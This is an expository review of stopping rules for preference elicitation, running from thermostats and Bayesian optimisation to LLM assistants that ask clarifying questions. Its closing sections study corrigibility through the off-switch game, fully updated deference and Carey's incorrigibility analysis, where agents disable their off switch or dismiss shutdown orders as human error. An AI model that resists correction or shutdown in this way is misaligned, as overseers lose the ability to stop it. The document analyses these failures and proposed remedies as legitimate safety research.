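Perhaps the most natural rule is to stop when the estimated optimum hasn't changed for a while. *Applying Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression to Computational Fluid Dynamics Problems* (2021), which is about expensive simulations of fluid flow, points out that nobody knows beforehand how many unchanged rounds are enough, and that in practice the available computing budget sets the number. The paper adds that the distance between successive trials is a poor stopping criterion in problems with many parameters, because exploration keeps moving the search to different places.

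With people, the right number of rounds depends on how reliable their answers are. In the earlier example, option A is certainly worth 0.6 and option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The scheme recommends A at first and keeps asking whether the person would like B. Suppose they would, so that A is worth 0.4 less to them than B. If they answer correctly 80% of the time, a single "yes" is enough to switch the recommendation to B, and there is only a 3% chance that it stays at A throughout the first five answers. If they answer correctly 60% of the time, the switch requires two more "yes" answers than "no" answers, and the chance of five answers without a change is 47%. A rule that stops after five unchanged rounds would therefore leave almost half of these people with A. The rule would have to wait for about 38 unchanged rounds to bring that share below 5%.

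A recommendation can thus stay the same because there is nothing left to learn or because the answers are too weak to change it. The rule does not distinguish between these cases, and neither does the one-step value of information.

Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad (2025), in *Constrained multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization with automatic stop condition*, offer a more refined version for engineering design, where a computer simulation takes the place of the person. After each round, their program finds the best value that its current model predicts anywhere. Their condition for stopping amounts to

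$$\frac{\text{variance of that value over the last 10 rounds}}{\text{variance over all rounds so far}} < 0.01.$$

The estimate's standard deviation over the last ten rounds must therefore be less than a tenth of what it was over the whole run. Dividing one variance by the other removes the units. The stated aim is to wait for the location of the optimum to stabilise, but the formula tracks the optimum's value. That would be an advantage for a tolerant office worker, since the value can settle while the location drifts along the flat part of the curve.

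But wild first guesses make the ratio's denominator large, so a program that starts badly can more easily count as settled later on. A program that is nearly right from the beginning, with small fluctuations that never change in size, has a ratio close to 1 and may never stop. The threshold also isn't the same for every problem. Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad raised it from 0.01 to 0.5 for a problem with 20 parameters, which lets the program stop when the recent standard deviation is still 71% of the overall one.

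The tests covered five design problems, with ten runs of each. On the largest problem, a version of the method that used only the accurate simulation ended between about 4% and 19% from the optimum. A rival program called Turbo, which always ran for 60 rounds, ended between 9% and 30% away and used more simulations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the two programs also search differently. After ten rounds, the last ten rounds are all the rounds, so the ratio is exactly 1, and an office worker would have used up the whole budget before the rule could stop.

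### False stops

Any stopping signal that fluctuates will eventually fall below its threshold by chance. Xie and colleagues call the results spurious stops and attribute them to the early instability that led them to ban stopping during the first 20 trials, and to the program's possible failure to find the best candidate, which makes the best available improvement look smaller than it is. In problems with many parameters, they therefore average the stopping signal over the last 20 trials.

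In one of their runs, on an artificial function with eight parameters, a dip in the raw signal ended the search after 24 trials, with a regret plus cost of 4.04. With averaging, the search continued to trial 119 and finished at 2.78. Over 50 runs, averaging helped with both selection methods the rule was designed for, and it helped most when costs varied sharply between options. It did not help with Thompson sampling, which tries whatever looks best on one randomly drawn curve. In the run they illustrate, averaging only delayed stopping from trial 71 to trial 215.

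The thermostat uses the same remedy on a smaller scale, since it stops only after three low values in a row. If the expected improvement drops to its final level after the sixth answer, the earliest possible stop is after the eighth, an hour later. A computer can easily wait 20 trials for confirmation, but with a limit of ten queries, each extra round uses a tenth of the interview. A designer therefore has a strong reason to seek confirmation from the person, whose "satisfied" is meaningful by itself, rather than from a noisy calculation.

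### Small changes and correct predictions

Some schemes stop when a new answer barely changes the model's estimate. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Questioning ends when the reduction in uncertainty falls below a small preset value.

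An answer can also change nothing because the question was poor or the model handled the reply incorrectly. The thermostat is an extreme case: its model, as printed, ignores "satisfied", so this kind of rule would stop at the first such reply and leave participant 4 at 22°C. A designer could reduce the risk by requiring several small changes in a row, or by using information gain to estimate how much the best remaining question could reveal.

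Computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the earlier answers, must also decide when to stop. They commonly stop when the standard error of the candidate's estimated ability is small enough, or when the test reaches a maximum length. The first rule is close to the thermostat's limit on the width of the interval, but it suits an exam better. An exam is meant to produce a score, whereas a thermostat only needs to find a good setting. Examiners can also express the score on a scale fixed by a large population of candidates. With a standard error of 0.3 population standard deviations, the 95% interval is about 1.2 standard deviations wide, and everyone who uses the scores can judge whether that is good enough.

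One can also stop when the scheme can predict the person's answers. Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, study people who sort options into ordered categories, as a bank does with credit ratings. In their method, the person repeatedly sorts the option whose category is most uncertain. The questions stop after a set number or when the method reaches a target accuracy on the options the person hasn't been asked about.

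Accuracy is easy to understand and needs no unit of utility, but calculating it requires knowing the right category for each remaining option. Li and colleagues could calculate it because their experiments used data sets that already contained the answers. In a real interview, the only way to learn the right categories is to ask the person, and the stopping rule is meant to avoid those extra questions.

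A scheme could instead record a prediction before each question and count how many are correct. But a short run of correct predictions is weak evidence, since a model that is right 70% of the time will get five in a row right 17% of the time. And if the scheme always asks the question whose answer is most uncertain, its predictions are tested only on the hardest cases, so its record may look poor even when its estimate of the person's utility function is good. A few questions picked at random would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy, but the person would have to answer them in addition to the others.

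## What do inconsistent or indifferent answers do to a stopping rule?

Most of the rules so far assume that people's errors are independent and that all their answers come from one fixed utility function. Real people violate both assumptions. Some violations make a rule stop too early, and others make it stop too late. The most troublesome ones hardly affect when it stops, but result in high confidence in the wrong option.

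### Errors near the point of indifference

The thermostat's main safeguard is that the occupant must say "satisfied" twice in a row. Suppose someone says it by mistake 30% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of two mistakes in any one pair of queries is 9%, but ten queries contain nine overlapping pairs, so the chance of two mistakes in a row somewhere among them is 50%. The actual rule is safer because both answers must come at the same temperature. If the thermostat repeated a wrong setting on three separate occasions, the chance of at least one false stop would be 25%.

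Requiring three "satisfied" answers in a row would cut the 50% to 16% but lengthen the interview for people who are already comfortable. Someone who says "satisfied" 80% of the time at their favourite temperature needs 2.8 queries on average to say it twice in a row and 4.8 to say it three times, which means another hour in the office.

People comparing two options mostly err when the options are close in utility, which limits the harm. Under the probit model, the average loss from relying on a single answer is the gap in utility times the chance that the person picks the worse option. This loss is at most $0.24\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in each perceived utility. These errors are more likely to make a rule stop too late. If two flats are almost equally good, the scheme's favourite may keep switching between them, and a rule that requires a stable favourite will keep asking questions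 even though either flat would do.

If a scheme allows for no errors, contradictory answers can rule out every possible utility function. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) avoids this with an error budget like the one Vayanos and colleagues use.

A scheme can also avoid hard questions, those close to the person's point of indifference. In Chajewska and colleagues' replays, the average distance from that point fell to 0.13 by the third question but was 0.21 over 20 questions, so the questions didn't keep getting harder.

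### When two options really are equal

Someone who has no preference but must choose will pick at random, and the model will treat the choice as evidence. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, add a third answer, "about equal". They assume that people give it when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold $\gamma$. If the true gap in utility is $\Delta$, the probability of this answer is

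$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma-\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\gamma-\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The table uses $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.04$.

| Gap in utility | Picks the worse option if forced to choose | Picks the worse option if "about equal" is allowed | Says "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 52% |
| 0.04 | 24% | 8% | 42% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.12 | 2% | 0.2% | 8% |

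Allowing the answer "about equal" replaces many of the mistakes people would otherwise make, as it did for the simulated users in Bıyık and colleagues' tests of easy questions. The answer is also informative, because it raises the odds that there is no gap between the two options, rather than a gap of 0.12, about sevenfold.

Erarslan and colleagues tested the model on seven standard test functions, with simulated users who found between 10% and 34% of random pairs about equal. After 30 rounds, the version that learned the threshold from the answers had lower average regret on all seven than the same method with the threshold fixed at zero. On one function, for example, its average regret was 0.020, compared with 0.031. An existing method did better when the simulated users always had a definite preference, but modelling indifference began to help once they found roughly 10% of random pairs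 about equal.

They also tried it with three operators of a food extruder, a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. Each new sample took 5 to 10 minutes to make, and the operator compared it only with the one before, while both were warm. In 30 rounds, each operator said "about equal" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final settings. They then tried one to four times to find something better, by any means they liked, and preferred none of the results. The test was small and had no control group, but it included a check that the office trial lacked.

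A rule that stops after two "about equal" answers could stop too early, with two bad options. Erarslan and colleagues point out that operators often can't choose between two samples because both are poor in different ways. An "about equal" answer only compares the two options, so it doesn't show that the person is satisfied with either.

Ignoring indifference tends to make a rule stop too late. Participant 5 in the office trial was content at five different temperatures, so a rule that waited for a narrow interval would have used up every query. A learned threshold might supply the tolerance that regret rules need, so that the scheme could stop once the remaining loss was probably too small for the person to notice. Erarslan and colleagues used a fixed number of rounds, so they didn't test this. A difference that nobody can taste may also still matter for other reasons, such as health.

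### How the interface changes the answers

Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six ways of collecting answers in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022). They recruited 635 people online and analysed data from 360, with 30 people for each combination of interface and task. One task was to get a good summary of a news article from a language model with four adjustable settings. The other was to improve the colours of a photo with five adjustable settings. Each person worked on three articles or three photos.

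The six interfaces were a single rating slider, a choice between two options with ties allowed, several sliders at once, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, and a ranking with ties in which people could also show how far apart the options were. All had an "I don't know" option. The first four rounds showed more or less random settings. After that, an optimiser proposed the options, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, within a limit of 20 rounds.

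People who used the single slider took significantly more rounds before stopping than those who chose between two options. The number of rounds did not differ clearly between pairs and rankings. With rankings, the fitted model implies about seven rounds for a typical article and nine for a typical photo, so most people stopped well before the limit.

Two of the rankings differed only in whether they allowed ties. In the text task, people who couldn't record a tie said "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. In the photo task, they said it about twice as often, a difference that could be chance. Some "I don't know" answers therefore seem to be ties that people had no way to record. When people could also show the distances between items, they recorded two to four times as many ties as in the plain ranking with ties.

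For the pair and ranking interfaces, the optimiser discarded ties and "I don't know" answers because its model could not use them. Discarded answers leave the posterior unchanged, as "satisfied" did in the thermostat's model, so a rule that ends questioning when the estimate stops changing could do so too early.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances, but the evidence that it finds better results is mixed. They report that their optimiser learned a higher utility with this interface than with the pair or the other rankings. Their table for the text task, however, shows a higher utility for the pair and no significant difference from the other two rankings. Utilities learned from different kinds of answer also may not share a scale. The study excluded people who answered implausibly fast, which is sensible for comparing interfaces but removes some of the careless answers that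 a stopping rule would have to handle.

### Answers that depend on the order of questions

Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer interviews about living with Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder. The interviews differed only in how they searched for the point of indifference. One changed the value on offer in small steps, and the other alternated between high and low values. Utilities averaged 0.10 to 0.15 higher with the small steps, both for severe anaemia with an enlarged spleen and for chronic bone pain.

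The difference was still there when the volunteers repeated the interview in the second and third weeks, and the two groups showed no sign of converging on one true value. Lenert and colleagues conclude that the interview strongly influences people's utilities and may even create them.

The psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a possible mechanism, called query theory, in which people construct a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions bring more reasons to mind. Someone selling an object thinks first of reasons to keep it, while a buyer thinks first of reasons not to want it, so the seller names a higher price. When experimenters asked people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the difference in price shrank or disappeared.

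Order effects can make a rule stop on the wrong option without making it stop at the wrong time, because biased answers can still be consistent with one another. A bias of 0.10 is five times the threshold of 0.02 that Chajewska and colleagues used for the expected loss. The harm depends on how much the biased utility affects the decision. If the outcome has a 5% chance of happening, the bias shifts the decision's expected utility by only 0.005, but if the outcome is certain, the shift is the full 0.10.

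Active schemes are vulnerable to order effects because each person's answers determine the order of their questions. Erarslan and colleagues' model doesn't account for these effects, although their operators always tasted the new sample after the old one. The office trial had a similar weakness, since everyone began in a cool room. Starting some people in a warm room would have shown whether the starting temperature mattered.

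### Gambles that break expected utility

Standard gambles assume that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Yet most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair divides both chances by four. No utility function fits both choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's cumulative prospect theory explains them by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

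In *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, Hines and Larson (2010) simulated a user of this kind. Suppose the user assigns a utility of 1 to $3,500, 0 to $0 and 0.75 to some smaller sum. The simulation's weighting function gives a 93% chance a weight of only 75%, so the user is indifferent between the smaller sum and a 93% chance of $3,500. The scheme therefore assigns the smaller sum a utility of 0.93.

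Now the scheme must recommend either a 95% chance of the smaller sum or an 85% chance of $3,500. It calculates 0.88 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so it recommends the first. But the second is better by the user's own weighting of the probabilities, at 0.65 against 0.59. Even if that weighting is treated as a mistake to be corrected, the second is still better, at 0.85 against 0.71 with the true utilities and the actual probabilities.

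Hines and Larson ran an existing scheme on this choice with many different sums, stopping when the minimax regret was at most 0.01. The user's actual regret exceeded the supposed maximum in 31.5% of runs, and by more than 0.1 in 12.5%. They chose probabilities near 0 and 1, where the two theories differ most, so failures should be rarer in ordinary decisions. But the simulated user never gave a random or contradictory answer, so there was no inconsistency to reveal the error.

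Asking more questions can make this worse. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, simulated a similar person choosing between financial gambles. When their method wrongly assumed expected utility, each answer narrowed the set of possible functions around the wrong one, and from 40 queries on the set excluded the true function.

Better questions can remove the distortion. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe compare gambles that use the same probabilities. Suppose raising one prize from $100 to $150 exactly makes up for cutting the other from $20 to $10, and raising it again from $150 to $210 makes up for the same cut. The two increases then add the same utility, however the person distorts the probabilities. The method usually takes a few more questions.

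Hines and Larson's version, designed to work with minimax regret, needed about 14 preliminary questions before it could start reducing regret. It also asks people to name the exact amount at which two gambles are equally good, and Hines and Larson acknowledge that people may not be able to answer accurately enough.

### Tired people and changing preferences

Chajewska and colleagues say fatigue limits how many questions a person can answer, but they don't measure when it sets in. Suppose a tired person's answers fall from 80% correct to 60%, but the model still assumes 80%. As in the earlier example with options A and B, a rule that stops when the expected loss falls below a threshold will stop too early. The model also overestimates the value of the next question, so a rule that compares this value with the burden of asking will continue too long. Someone who is fed up may also say "satisfied"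 just to finish, which ends the interview early under any rule that counts approvals.

If preferences change during the interview, old answers count against new ones. When answers are 80% reliable, each one multiplies the odds of the chosen option over the other by four. It then takes six answers for the new favourite to cancel six for the old one, or three hours in the office study. A rule that requires agreement may run out of queries, while one that stops on a high probability may already have chosen the old favourite. In a simulation, *PREFER* (2026), which learns what readers want from summaries of product reviews, followed a gradual shift in preferences but lagged behind it.

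A change in preferences after the interview is harder to detect because the scheme has stopped asking questions. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that remember a user's preferences in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. In one set of tests, 40 simulated users asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and gave the assistants another round of practice. The table shows how often each assistant did the right thing in tests without feedback.

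| Assistant | Before the change | After the change and more practice |
|---|---|---|
| Has no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the assistant that only asked beforehand did worse than the one with no memory. It rarely asked because its notes left it with no uncertainty about what the user wanted. In a shopping test, it did better after the change, scoring 56.0%, but the assistant that did both scored 70.3%. Liang and colleagues also prove that an assistant that is never uncertain and never learns from corrections can make mistakes whose expected number grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it corrects its memory after the first mistake, it makes at most about one mistake per change.

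### Which remedies help

Repeating a question reduces the effect of random errors. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. Repetition does not correct a steady bias, as Lenert and colleagues' later interviews showed. A scheme would have to approach the same question from a different direction to reveal an order effect.

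Estimating how noisy each person's answers are would help determine how far to trust them, but a short interview gives too few answers to estimate either that noise or the person's threshold for "about equal" precisely. If someone answers "about equal" three times in 30, the 95% credible interval for their true rate of giving that answer runs from about 4% to 26%, with a uniform prior.

Erarslan and colleagues fixed the noise setting instead, and found that making it four times larger or smaller barely affected how well their method found the best option. But a wrong setting can still distort a stopping rule's estimate of expected loss, so guessing it there is not safe.

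Another approach is to make the recommendation less sensitive to errors. Vayanos and colleagues tested their limit on total error with 50 simulated people, some of whom answered inconsistently. Worst-case regret rose only mildly when the simulated people didn't fit the assumed model. Such a limit doesn't correct a bias present in every answer.

Letting people decline to choose takes little effort and prevents some errors, provided that the model can use the answer. "About equal" should move the two estimated utilities closer together, whereas "I don't know" may mean that the person needs more information. People don't always distinguish these answers. Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between moving the slider to the middle and ticking "I don't know" among participants whose interface had no way to record a tie, though the data were too weak to show that the two meant the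 same.

Reopening the questioning later is the only one of these remedies that deals with preferences that change after the interview. It also makes stopping too early less harmful. If an office worker can complain after one day at the wrong temperature, the mistake lasts one day instead of a 60-day season, so the first interview can be shorter. This works when people experience the result, notice what is wrong and can still change it. A patient who has already had a risky test can't undo it, so the scheme has to deal with doubtful answers before making its recommendation.

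## How do AI assistants decide that they have asked enough?

The schemes described so far picked each question from a set that a designer wrote, and the person answered with a click or a number. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can ask anything, and the user can reply in whole sentences. Someone who mentions that they never eat spicy food has ruled out hundreds of restaurants.

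A language model also starts with a much richer prior. Chajewska and colleagues had the utilities of 51 women, whereas the model has learned from text by a vast number of people. To take an example from *When to Ask a Question*, a model asked for a picture of a flag next to the Eiffel Tower will assume the flag is French. Guesses like this save the user trouble, but they favour common tastes.

This freedom makes it harder to know when to stop. An assistant can't check that every remaining question has a low score, because there is no list of remaining questions. Often there is also no single decision to improve, so there is no formula for the value of information. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer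 may carry one bit of information, but only the first is much use to the recruiter.

An assistant can let its language model judge which questions are worth asking. De Lima and Yang had 11 models judge whether each of 142 short arguments was worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. The correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and one model's scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other's. Two assistants using different models would therefore probably stop asking at different points, even with the same instructions.

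### Trading questions against wrong guesses

*When to Ask a Question* treats the problem as a trade between effort and fit. A user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences about, say, a holiday. The assistant asks about $k$ of them and guesses the rest. If it gets $B$ wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B,$$

so answering a question is exactly as bad as having one preference wrong.

The assistant can guess some of a user's preferences from others because they are correlated. Each user belongs to one of two groups, such as budget and luxury travellers, whose typical preferences are opposite. Each of the user's preferences differs from the group's typical one with probability $p$. The assistant knows $p$ and both groups' typical preferences, but not which group the user belongs to.

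With $n = 10$, $p = 0.1$ and two groups of equal size, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences wrong on average, for a utility of 5. One answer identifies the group with 90% probability. Each of the other nine guesses is then right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the expected number of mistakes is 1.62 and the expected utility is $10 - 1 - 1.62 = 7.38$.

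| Questions | Groups of equal size | 90% of users in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 7.02 |

A second question isn't worthwhile when the groups are equal. Its answer either agrees with the first or leaves a tie, so the assistant has no reason to change its other guesses. The question only reveals one preference, which the assistant would have guessed correctly 82% of the time.

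If 90% of users are in one group, asking nothing gives the highest average utility, 8.20, but majority users get 9 and minority users get only 1. The model fixes the number of questions in advance, so it overstates how much average utility is lost by helping the minority. Suppose the assistant instead asks one question, and asks a second only if the first answer is unusual for the majority. Minority users then get about 6.0 and majority users 7.9. The average falls to 7.75, but minority users gain 5 each while the rest lose about 1.

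*When to Ask a Question* also tests the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question subtracted 0.3 from the utility. Asking one or two questions was no better on average than asking none, but asking three was, and four gave the highest average utility. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would have asked nothing. When the designer gave much more weight to the worst-served users, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

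The number of questions therefore depends both on how much the assistant knows and on whose utility the designer maximises. The model assumes that the assistant knows how common each taste is, that users always answer correctly and that every question is equally tiresome.

### Stopping when the questions get much less informative

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns a person's values from survey answers and adjusts a language model to match them. The system represents these values as 32 numbers and maintains a posterior over them. Its prior comes from thousands of other people's answers to the same survey.

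To choose a question, VISTA draws 64 samples from the posterior. For each question it hasn't asked, it estimates how much the answer would reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions, which are the answers it has to predict. This measures information gain about those answers rather than about the person's whole set of values. VISTA then asks the question with the highest estimated gain.

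VISTA stops asking when the best remaining question scores less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what the person's first question scored. If the first question scored 0.20 bits and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, it would stop once every remaining question scored below 0.02 bits. Xu and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ using a separate group of respondents. Because everyone starts from the same prior, the first score should be nearly the same for everyone, so the rule probably works much like a fixed threshold in bits.

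One test of VISTA used 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, whose answers were already on file. VISTA could ask each person up to ten of about 131 questions and then had to predict eight other answers. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average, by which point it had achieved 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that the person's full set of answers would have brought. Asking all ten questions added only 0.32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.85.

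Xu and colleagues emphasise that VISTA needs only 6% of the questionnaire. Most of that reduction comes from the limit of ten questions, which is already under 8% of the questionnaire. The stopping rule removed about two more questions. The fixed numbers of questions they list are one, two, five and ten, but not eight, so asking everyone eight might have worked just as well. The improvement is also modest. In a separate test, a person's full answers raised the value model's accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%.

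A standard computerised adaptive test stopped sooner, after 6.7 questions, but achieved only 31% of the improvement. It places each person on a single scale, although people's values vary in more than one way, so it assigned high confidence to a score that left most of their answers unexplained.

VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world. It stopped after about eight of the 33 questions, having achieved 62.5% of the improvement. In all these tests the answers came from completed surveys, so nobody could tire of VISTA's questions or answer differently because of their order.

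Some assistants must keep deciding when to ask over weeks of use. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and must choose what to do when something contradicts them, such as keeping the old preference or replacing it. It asks the user when the entropy over these actions exceeds a threshold. Hossain and colleagues set that threshold so that the assistant asks at most once in twelve interactions. The limit on questions therefore determines how uncertain the assistant must be before it asks.

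### Finding preferences that users don't mention

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can uncover a user's preferences by asking questions in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*. In one task, a simulated user wanted advice and had one to three hidden preferences. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one per turn. After each answer, the assistant wrote its advice, and a language model judge checked whether it fitted every hidden preference. If it did, the conversation ended.

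The table gives the range over four assistants: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Failures count as ten turns.

| Topic | Success, one preference | Turns | Success, three preferences | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 1.8–2.4 | 87–93% | 2.3–5.2 |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 4.0–4.3 | 70–87% | 4.4–6.6 |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 3.1–4.8 | 67–73% | 4.8–6.0 |
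| Restaurants | 77–90% | 2.8–4.7 | 20–67% | 6.1–8.8 |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 5.4–6.7 | 17–50% | 7.6–9.1 |

These were small models, and today's are far more capable, so the success rates are out of date. The differences between topics are more informative. A limit of five questions would be more than enough for medical care but too low for shopping.

The order of the questions mattered too. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and never ate spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and had the answer in three turns. Qwen asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until the fifth turn. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to avoid this by asking general questions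 first. They take a written profile of a film fan, remove one fact at a time, starting with the most specific, and train the model to ask for the missing fact. With a new user, the model starts with genres and works down to details such as directors.

The benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant can determine when to stop asking, because a judge that has access to the hidden preferences ends each conversation. An assistant in real use has no such judge. Three other language models reviewed the judge's work and found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

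Asking more questions wouldn't fix the most common errors, either. Assistants often learned a preference, then contradicted it later in the conversation or only partly accounted for it in their advice.

In a similar task with text summaries, Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried showing the user a draft each turn, which the user could criticise instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%, and the average number of turns fell from 6.5 to 4.6. They doubt that real users would put in this much effort, but the improvement suggests that an assistant can stop asking earlier if the user will look at its output and object.

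### Questions make people check less

Unfortunately, asking questions seems to make people less likely to object to a bad answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements, and in two of the three decisions the assistant's answer broke one requirement. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering.

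| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and flawed answers by similar amounts, so people became no better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the questions let the assistant follow people's preferences, while it picked at random for the other group. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of following preferences from the effect of being asked.

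People who were asked questions were also more likely to accept a flawed answer if the mistake was in a part that a question had covered (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). As an example of a mistake elsewhere, the assistant in the lock task might ask whether people wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their choice but would arrive a week after the deadline.

This makes approval a weaker signal to stop asking. In the office trial, two answers of "satisfied" were good evidence because people can feel whether a room is comfortable, but they notice a missed deadline only if they check. The participants weren't buying real locks, though, and people might read more carefully with their own money at stake.

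### When an agent sees no value in being corrected

An assistant that acts on a user's behalf must accept the user's objections as well as predict them. Safety researchers study this with assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing their utility function, and treats the person's actions as evidence about it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple case. A robot is considering an action with utility $u$ to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows $u$ and never errs, they allow the action only when $u$ is positive. The gain from waiting is then

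$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

This is the value of the information in the person's decision, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome of the action, and it shrinks to zero as the robot's uncertainty disappears.

Suppose the action is worth 1 if it is good and −2 if it is bad.

| Probability that it is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
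|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

If the person sometimes errs, the robot waits only while the probability is below about 0.974. Above that, it estimates that disabling the switch is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when they model the person's errors as becoming rarer as the stakes rise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers to a person because it is uncertain will stop once it has learned all it expects to learn from them. It may still be uncertain, but it has no reason to wait if the person's reaction wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

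An assistant that has stopped asking questions can still benefit from correction. It may stop because the next answer would raise expected utility by 0.01 while asking would lower it by 0.02, but it would still gain from a correction that the user offered unprompted. Once obtained, information that an agent is free to ignore can't lower its expected utility. An off switch is different because the agent can't ignore it. If the agent waits for the person to decide whether to switch it off, and expects its own decision to be better than the person's, then it expects waiting to lower its utility.

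### Is that a fault?

Ignoring the person can be right if the agent knows better. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) proved that departing from a person's orders doesn't lower expected utility if the agent's posterior is correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring an erring human's shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug.

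*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes the case for calling it a bug by examining agents whose model is wrong. In the paper's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

The faulty system always takes the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If the person orders it to stop, it treats the order as a human error, because stopping is not better in any case it considers. Its correct prior over which case it is in makes no difference. In 5% of games the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No instructions can make up for this loss, because the most anyone can gain is 2.

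Elicitation schemes have the same problem when they rule out the person's true utility function. A thermostat that makes this mistake leaves someone slightly cold, but an agent that can resist being switched off could do much more damage.

### Proposed remedies

Carey's first remedy is to hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it starts on the risky one anyway. This earns 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

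It fails if the system can avoid situations where the person could give the order. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only matches what the system expects to lose by shutting down, the system still avoids the switch whenever that brings some small benefit.

Another remedy is to give the agent a wider prior, so that it never becomes too sure. Carey accepts that the theorems about deference would hold for a system that was uncertain about everything that could matter, but doubts that anyone could build one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also points out that a very uncertain robot defers so often that it is of little use.

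Milli and colleagues suggest that the agent obey for a set number of steps, then check whether its model predicts the person's orders accurately. This test could catch the sign error, because the person would keep giving orders that are mistakes according to the model. Carey replies that a system protected against only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

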